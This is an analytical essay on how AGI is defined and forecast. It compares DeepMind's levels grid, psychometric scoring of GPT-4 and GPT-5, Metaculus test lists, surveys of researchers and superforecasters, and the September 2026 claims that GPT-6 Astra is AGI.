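"Levels of AGI", a DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), reviews nine existing definitions and sets out six principles for a better one. The principles concern what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They leave out physical tasks but include the ability to learn new skills. They also count what a system can do in tests, so a model can qualify before it is released.

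The result is a grid with performance on one axis, from no AI (level 0) to better than every human (level 5). The other axis separates narrow systems, which do one task or a few, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from about 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
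| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Above level 1, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots reached this standard for short essays and simple programs but not for mathematics or factual accuracy, and classified them as "Emerging AGI".

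Because of that label, a law that applied to "AGI" and cited the grid without naming a level would cover Llama 2. The paper that introduced the grid matches OpenAI's charter definition to level 4, several other well-known definitions to level 2 and one to level 1, so by its account people use the same word for systems at very different levels.

The word "most" is as vague here as in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks belong in the test, how many a system has to pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are required. They expected the threshold to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also wrote that finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't is enough to show that the system has not reached a given level. These two views are hard to reconcile without specifying how many tasks a system may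 fail.

### What DeepMind has published since

A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but did not settle the choices the paper had left open. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper and a DeepMind co-founder who helped popularise the term AGI, has also offered a simpler scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

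In Legg's proposed test, a system first has to pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for weak points, and the system qualifies if they find none. This deals with the task-list problem fairly well, because nobody has to write down every task in advance and a developer can't train a model for questions that the searchers haven't thought of yet.

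In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Legg describing AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus complains that this changed the standard the two had publicly discussed a year before. Splitting the term into minimal and full AGI partly answers the complaint, as long as people say which one they mean.

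*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) specified the test in more detail. It divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one does and doesn't know), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. People and machines would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and each system would get a percentile for each faculty. The paper doesn't combine the ten percentiles into one number. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

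DeepMind's researchers have a careful plan for measuring an AI system against people, but nobody can yet carry out all of it. They say that good enough tests don't exist yet, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and scores two models against that standard. To make the definition measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many different tests to many people and finding which tests the same people tended to do well or badly on. Each cluster of tests suggests an underlying ability.

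Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities for machines and gave each a tenth of the total score. Most of the tasks are easy for people, such as putting nonsense words in alphabetical order or recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system from the task descriptions, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a system for the exam, but it also means that two graders can give the same system different scores.

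| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

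GPT-5 scored full marks in reading and mathematics but zero for storing new memories, which the paper compares to amnesia. Its score for retrieving stored knowledge was no better than GPT-4's, because both models often hallucinated.

The 57% is now old, but nobody seems to have published a total for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A new total would reflect progress in some areas but not others. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, for example, so a later model can't gain any there, however much better it is at mathematics.

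### How the average decides

By the paper's definition, only a score of 100% counts as AGI. At that threshold, the method of averaging the ten abilities doesn't matter, because no average reaches 100% unless every ability does. But few legislators would want a threshold of 100%. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, so the law would not cover a system that was slow at this but perfect at everything else.

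When the threshold is below 100%, the choice of average can determine whether a system meets it. Suppose a law applies to any system that scores at least 80%. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at zero has an arithmetic mean of 90%, so the law covers it. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero, so a law using that average would not cover it. A system with every ability at 90% scores 90% on both averages, so the arithmetic mean doesn't distinguish it from the first system, which may be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

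Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to repair the total itself. The complaint is that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another, whereas in people the abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory. Fourati uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For ten scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ it is

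$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. Lowering *p* gives weaker scores more influence on the result. For scores of 100% and 25%, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%.

Fourati doesn't pick one value of *p*. The final measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values from −1 to 1:

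$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

The formula is undefined for negative *p* if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. GPT-5 then scores 58% at *p* = 1 (one percentage point above the published total), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and roughly 0% at −0.5 and −1. Its overall score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean, with no floor under zeros | Coherence-based score |
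|---|---|---|---|
| Every ability at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at zero | 90% | 0% | About 38% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |

The measure does what Fourati wanted, which is to lower the scores of systems with uneven abilities without reducing them all to zero. But it is very sensitive to changes in scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 1%, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point and its coherence-based score by about twelve points. Graders working from loose task descriptions could easily disagree over whether a model deserves 0% or 1%, and in this case the disagreement would change the coherence-based score by more than a perfect score in a new ability would add to the arithmetic mean.

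Fourati supports this by noting that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and the figures would not have matched with a different choice of benchmark.

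A law could more simply require a minimum score in every ability. Fourati considers this and reasonably rejects it, because the lowest score doesn't show any progress until the weakest ability improves. That matters for measuring progress, but a legislator only needs to know whether a system meets the minimum.

### Would any person pass?

A person blind from birth would lose all ten points for visual processing and most of the four points for visual tasks under working memory, and would score in the mid-eighties at best. Yet blind people can be judges or mathematicians, and nobody doubts that they are generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues are more careful, noting that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

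People with amnesia are harder to classify. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, the American Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but his IQ remained normal. In this scheme he would score zero or close to it for long-term memory storage. He certainly had general intelligence, but he couldn't have held most jobs. He should therefore count under a definition meant to identify minds, but probably not under one meant to identify possible replacements for workers.

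Even a sighted adult with a good memory would struggle to reach 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Three points are for generating images and short videos, which most people can't do without a camera. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree is not enough, so the adult in the definition is rarer than "well-educated" suggests.

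*Levels of AGI* has the same problem in a more extreme form, because its comparison group changes with the task. About one person in 1,500 speaks Finnish, so the median score among all people is zero, and a system that knows ten words beats it. If the comparison group is Finnish speakers, the system has to write as well as a typical Finnish speaker. The same goes for reading X-rays and drafting wills. A system that matched the median skilled adult on most such tasks would have the combined skills of a typical radiologist, lawyer and translator, which no human has.

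The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* mainly argues that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person, because people are the standard example of it. The essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for systems that reason at a human level but may lack long-term memory or perception.

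Burnell and colleagues come closer to the average person by giving everyone the same tasks, but being at least average at everything is also unusual. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, though, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the share would be one in eleven. Under the same assumptions, about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, the highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe.

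On the same assumptions, a system just above the human median in each of the ten faculties would outdo only about one person in eleven on all ten at once. The paper describes a system above every median as matching at least half of the human sample, which is right only for each faculty taken separately.

Legg and various DeepMind colleagues have compared machines with skilled adults, with most people and with adults who have finished secondary school. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg also co-wrote, uses the median person. These groups differ a good deal. The sample is restricted to people with secondary education because many real tasks depend on schooling, but this leaves out many of the world's adults. In countries where few people finish school, those who do are an unusual group, so a drafter who copied this definition would need to say which country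 the sample comes from.

The date of the human comparison also matters, as it does for OpenAI's charter, because people become more capable as their tools and education improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could even match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. They rule this out by comparing AGI with individuals today, and superintelligence with an imagined group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

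### Right once and right every time

AI models are less consistent than human adults, who can count the mugs on a table tomorrow if they can count them today. A single test doesn't show this difference. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it with 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

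Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4%. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to think helped much less with those than with text questions.

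Much of the drop occurs because even a small error rate compounds with repetition. A system that is right 97% of the time, and makes its errors at random, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. It has a 5% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. Ordinary work often has a hundred steps, but workers and AI agents both notice and correct some of their mistakes. The exam may also make models look less reliable than they would be in an office, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising.

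None of the definitions based on a human adult specifies how many times a system has to succeed. Burnell and colleagues come closest, warning that repeated runs of the same task can give very different results and asking evaluators to report the uncertainty. A policy definition should state the number of attempts. A system that is right once in four attempts might worry someone concerned about misuse, since the user can discard the failures, but an employer would want to know how often all four are right.

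A system could also pass the psychometric test reliably and still be bad at a job. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure cognitive abilities and leave out specialised know-how, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a system can keep a company's accounts. It wouldn't show that about a person either. Most graduates need training before they can do a job well, and a system with human-level memory could presumably be trained in the same way. A more serious worry is that the tasks are short. Planning gets one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and the sample task is to arrange a two-week trip to three cities. Passing it is weak evidence that a system can run a project for six months.

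### Human abilities and machine abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues defend using humans as the standard by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent more than a century working out how to test people. The comparison is useful for policy too, because laws and workplaces are designed on the assumption that people do the thinking. An official who knows that a system matches people in some respect can tell which of those assumptions to reexamine.

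But the ten abilities come from how scores vary among people, and machines' scores may not fall into the same groups. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found AI systems' abilities to be highly correlated with training compute, which suggests that machine abilities rise together but doesn't show that they divide into the same ten. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychological tests may not measure in a computer what they measure in a person. Burnell and colleagues, who built their framework on human psychology, think some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines. They also mention abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with laser light (LiDAR). Language models also take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it.

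An AI agent that keeps a file of notes and rereads it each morning could score close to zero for memory in one scheme and beat the median adult in another. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably mark it down. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that feeding a model huge amounts of text, or letting it search a database, hides the lack of a real memory and fails over tasks that take weeks. Burnell and colleagues would instead grade the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison the same tools.

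The second approach seems better for a policy definition because an agent whose notes work can do the job or the damage wherever it stores them, and a long enough test will reveal whether the notes fail over long tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a model's score then depends on the software around it. A developer could sell a model that scores below a threshold, and a customer could raise it above the threshold by adding a notes file.

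A definition of intelligence need not mention people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure for machines that might be very different from humans. It adds up an agent's performance over every task that a computer could set, and gives simpler tasks more weight. The weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the task, so a task that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. The measure needs no reference population, but nobody can compute the score exactly because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Nineteen years later, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, used the measure as theoretical grounding but set the level of AGI at the median human.

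### The three faults

If the purpose is to recognise when a machine has the kind of general intelligence people have, these definitions mostly include too little. No person would meet the standard for Competent AGI across a broad range of skilled tasks, and blind adults and most graduates would score below 100% on the psychometric test. Lowering its pass mark to 80% or 90% and keeping the arithmetic mean would include them, but also systems that can't remember what happened the day before. Minimal AGI fits this purpose best because it covers only what most people can do, though a strict search for weak points would exclude many individuals.

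The psychometric definition is over-inclusive for a rule about replacing workers, because a system could meet it without being able to do any particular job or complete a long task without mistakes. It is also under-inclusive for a rule about catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately and point out that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI.

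A machine could meet any of these definitions, because each ability exists in somebody, even if no one person has them all at the required level, and a machine could combine them. Morris and colleagues chose no tasks or pass mark, so nobody can tell whether a current system meets their definition as it stands. The same will be true of the framework of Burnell and colleagues until someone builds the missing tests. People can use the psychometric test now if they accept that graders will differ. Confirming that a system is a minimal AGI would take months of searching, and the developer would probably have released another model by then.

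## Forecasting questions about AGI

A forecast needs a definition that somebody can apply on a particular date, or nobody can tell whether the forecaster was right. Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and earn points for accuracy, therefore replaces AGI with a short list of tests. Researchers who survey experts usually describe AGI in a sentence or two, since they don't plan to score the answers. Both methods produce a year, which people tend to quote without the definition.

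### Two lists of tests

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) with four conditions that a typical college-educated person could supposedly meet with ease:

1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges chat with people and machines and try to tell which is which.
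2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.
3. It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

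One "unified" system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its SAT answers, for example, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs.

These conditions originally defined "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus later relabelled the result "weakly general AI", which was a sensible repair, and a second question has a harder list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a play-money prediction market, preserves an early wording:

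1. The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and do their best to unmask it.
2. Given a robot body and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1970s racing car, or something equivalent.
3. It scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
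4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only its first answer.

The reference population is different here, because each item on the second list has to be achievable by "at least some humans", and different people may be good at different items. Hardly anyone could score 90% across subjects from virology to international law, so the question has the same problem as DeepMind's comparison with the median skilled adult.

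| Condition | What could pass it alone | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: Loebner-type Turing test | A chatbot that is good at small talk | Disputed |
| Weak: Winograd schemas | A language model trained on such sentences | Met |
| Weak: SAT mathematics | A mathematics program that can read images | Met |
| Weak: *Montezuma's Revenge* | A program that plays Atari games | No accepted demonstration |
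| General: two-hour Turing test | A skilled impostor with no other use | No accepted demonstration |
| General: model car | An assembly robot | No accepted demonstration |
| General: exam questions | A program that only answers multiple-choice questions | Average met |
| General: programming problems | A program that only writes short code | Probably within reach, but few developers still report it |

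### Why each test is too easy alone

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Working out which object is too big seems to take common sense. Cohn, writing for the OECD, explains that researchers hoped problems of this kind were "AI-complete", meaning at least as hard as AI in general, so that a program that solved one could be used to solve everything else. Winograd schemas turned out not to be AI-complete, since language models became good at them while still making elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

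Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, objected more broadly to fixed test sets in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* in January 2026. He argued that developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see, and that a fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He prefers a work-based Turing test in which the judge can make up any task on the spot.

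The Turing test is the only test on the weak list with that kind of freedom. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can switch to whatever the machine does badly. But a judge can also identify the machine by asking for something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a crude insult. A machine can even fail by knowing too much, since no person could answer every question about medieval law in two seconds.

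### Lapsed prizes and faulty answer keys

The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver prize, so a condition that required winning it would now be impossible to meet. The wording "of the type that would win" allows an equivalent test, which anyone can organise, but people can still disagree about what counts as equivalent. The College Board has since replaced the paper SAT with a shorter digital exam, but the SAT condition can still be applied because the question names the years of the exam, so the old papers count. An early version also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders can't check that for a model trained on much of the internet, and later wording omits the limit.

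A worse fault in the general list was that some of its exam questions contained errors. In 2024 a team led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh checked a sample and found errors in 57% of the virology questions, including wrong answers in the key. A model that knew virology perfectly would therefore lose marks for correct answers, and could easily score below 75% in that subject. By March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the clause requiring 75% in every subject had been removed, leaving only the 90% average. The errors may or may not have been the reason, but they made the 75% mark nearly impossible to reach, however good the system.

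The same could happen to the model car. The question already links to an archived copy of the assembly guide, though the words "or the equivalent" allow another kit. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running list of AI milestones, records finger-level dexterity in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 but no completed assembly of the model Ferrari.

### Joined by "and"

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weak conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, which left only the Atari game. The credit to GPT-3 looks wrong, since OpenAI reported that it scored about 78% on Winogrande, the robust version that the question suggests, though later models have reached the required score. The Turing test result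 is more doubtful, because GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in chats of only five minutes, and Metaculus's moderators have read the Loebner condition as calling for judges who know how to catch a machine.

Joining conditions with "and" removes most of the over-inclusion, because an Atari program can't sit the SAT. It also adds up the under-inclusion. If a system that deserves the label has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the chances are independent, it has only a 66% chance of passing all four. The effect on the date is even larger. If the four conditions are first met together by one system, that can't happen before the slowest of them:

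$$T \geq \max(T_1, T_2, T_3, T_4)$$

A forecast of when an AI will meet the whole list therefore depends mostly on the item that takes longest to achieve. On the weak list, that may well be learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours, which no company needs an AI to do.

The forecasts fit this explanation. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026. By autumn 2025 the date had slipped to October 2027, although models had improved enormously. A year later it was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. Over roughly the same year, the date for the harder list, used in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, moved from June 2033 to 15 April 2030, as of November 2026. Both questions remain open. Someone who read only the titles would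 conclude that strong AI had come three years closer while the date for weak AI had hardly moved.

The problem also affects other forecasts. Metaculus asks how long after "a (weak) AGI" the first superintelligent AI will arrive, and the median answer in autumn 2026 was 28 months. Taken literally, that period could begin when someone gets around to having an AI system play an Atari game.

A narrow system could still meet the full list. A developer could train one network on schemas, SAT papers and the game, and it would be "unified" without being good at anything else. Readers of the general list disagree about whether it is too easy or too hard. Seven traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that it would admit something short of AGI, though so small a market is weak evidence. The software designer Andy Matuschak thinks it describes a weak superintelligence.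 Both views could be right, since the list requires more than any one person can do in some respects but omits other abilities, such as running a project for a month.

Metaculus's general question can resolve even if nobody runs its tests. It resolves on a demonstration, on a "confident credible statement" by the developer, or on a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses, whichever comes first. The second route relies on an interested party, as OpenAI's contract once did, although much less money depends on it. The three voters resemble the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, except that the voters have written criteria to apply.

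### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers used definitions with no tests. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. The survey took place in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. But in early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still called it the latest large survey of experts.

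Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves.

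The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. It reached 10% in 2027 and 2037.

The forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, but it should come no later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, unless an occupation is somehow more than its tasks. The probability of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as that of high-level machine intelligence. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had found a similar one among 352 researchers, and the 2022 survey found one too.

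Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may make automation seem further off than thinking about "every task". Some people may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or have forgotten the instruction to ignore adoption.

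The format of a question also matters. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues used both formats for both definitions, so format doesn't explain the 69-year gap between them, but it moved the answer by 17 years even when the definition stayed the same. A survey like this can show that many experts take early dates seriously, but 2047 is not a very stable estimate. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* treats the two wordings as one question and gets a pooled median of 2073, a date that neither group gave.

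### The panel of 2026

The newest comparable figures come from a smaller, repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026 it asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, when anyone would be able to buy a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

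This definition settles most of what OpenAI's charter left open, including which humans, which work, what cost and what year. But a system must still meet every condition on a long list, so failing at one occupation is enough to exclude it. The definition also excludes any model that a company keeps for its own use.

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. An unconditional 50% chance requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and a straight line between the two dates reaches 62.5% at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but the headline date of 2050 is clearly too early for an unconditional 50% chance.

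Strictly, the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. This makes an unwieldy definition decidable, but the forecast is then about the members' opinions rather than about machines. The institute had already corrected an earlier report over a question of this type, as recorded in the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel is also meant to run for only three years, so it will not exist to vote in 2047 unless somebody extends it. A footnote to the 2026 results describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

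Some of the panel's near-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by the evaluator METR. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

### Two forecasts from one laboratory

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gives much earlier dates. In November 2026, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by then at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Minimal AGI only has to do what most people can do. It needs no robot body and doesn't have to beat the best tenth of lawyers, so Legg's forecast for 2028 and the panel's for 2050 could both be right.

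A month earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*, Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. This is closer to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI in the interview that The Decoder covered. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, Legg's estimate would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year later than Hassabis's forecast of late 2029 at the latest.

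### Quoting only the date

| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus, general | November 2026 | One system passes four tests, including the model car | April 2030 |
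| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at desk work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The two forecasts of 2047 are for different things, though an official might take the matching year as agreement between two independent groups. The researchers of 2023 were forecasting machines that could lay bricks and fit pipes as well as do desk work, while the superforecasters of 2026 were forecasting only desk work. The superforecasters were therefore much more cautious, even with two and a half more years of progress to look at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026)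 makes the same point about rival measures of AGI, which are different quantities rather than competing estimates of one.

Even people who watch for the problem easily lose track of which definition a forecast used. Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to definitions, yet they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to ignore. Elsewhere they attach the 2047 date to machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower bar from an older survey. Such mistakes are likely because the surveys share the abbreviation HLMI but define it differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks.

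Officials need different forecasts for different decisions. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment and from its effects on society. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. A safety agency should care about when the capability first exists, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, while a labour ministry can usually wait for signs of deployment or social effects. In 2024 exercises, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

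Forecasters would still disagree if definitions were better. Sarma and colleagues note that people with the same training and data reach very different conclusions. Even with one careful definition, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a middle 50% range of 2039 to 2065. But forecasters can choose events that matter to somebody. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder" so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This threshold is hard to observe because nobody will test that choice, but a government would want to know about such a change.

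Metaculus's lists work fairly well for settling forecasts, because a judge can check most of the items and a committee can decide the rest. They are under-inclusive as a warning for policymakers, since a system that could do all the office work in a country would not count until it had also built a toy car. They are also over-inclusive, though less so, because a developer could train a system to pass the tests. It is possible to meet either list as it now stands. The surveys' definitions don't involve toy cars or video games, but "every task" and "every occupation" are even more under-inclusive as warnings, and nobody could check every task in an economy in time to act on the result.

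## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI was already here, while forecasters were still predicting that it was years or decades away. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose most prominent new skill is operating a computer much as an office worker does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

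Neither of them named a definition or a test. Other people supplied definitions over the following days, and Astra met only some of them.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's other statements were more cautious than his slogan. According to a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and expected the previous model, Astra or the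 next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold".

A poll could check that last claim, but the claim is about how people use the term "AGI", and it could come true because people lowered their thresholds for what counts. Making the claim also cost OpenAI little, because its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI.

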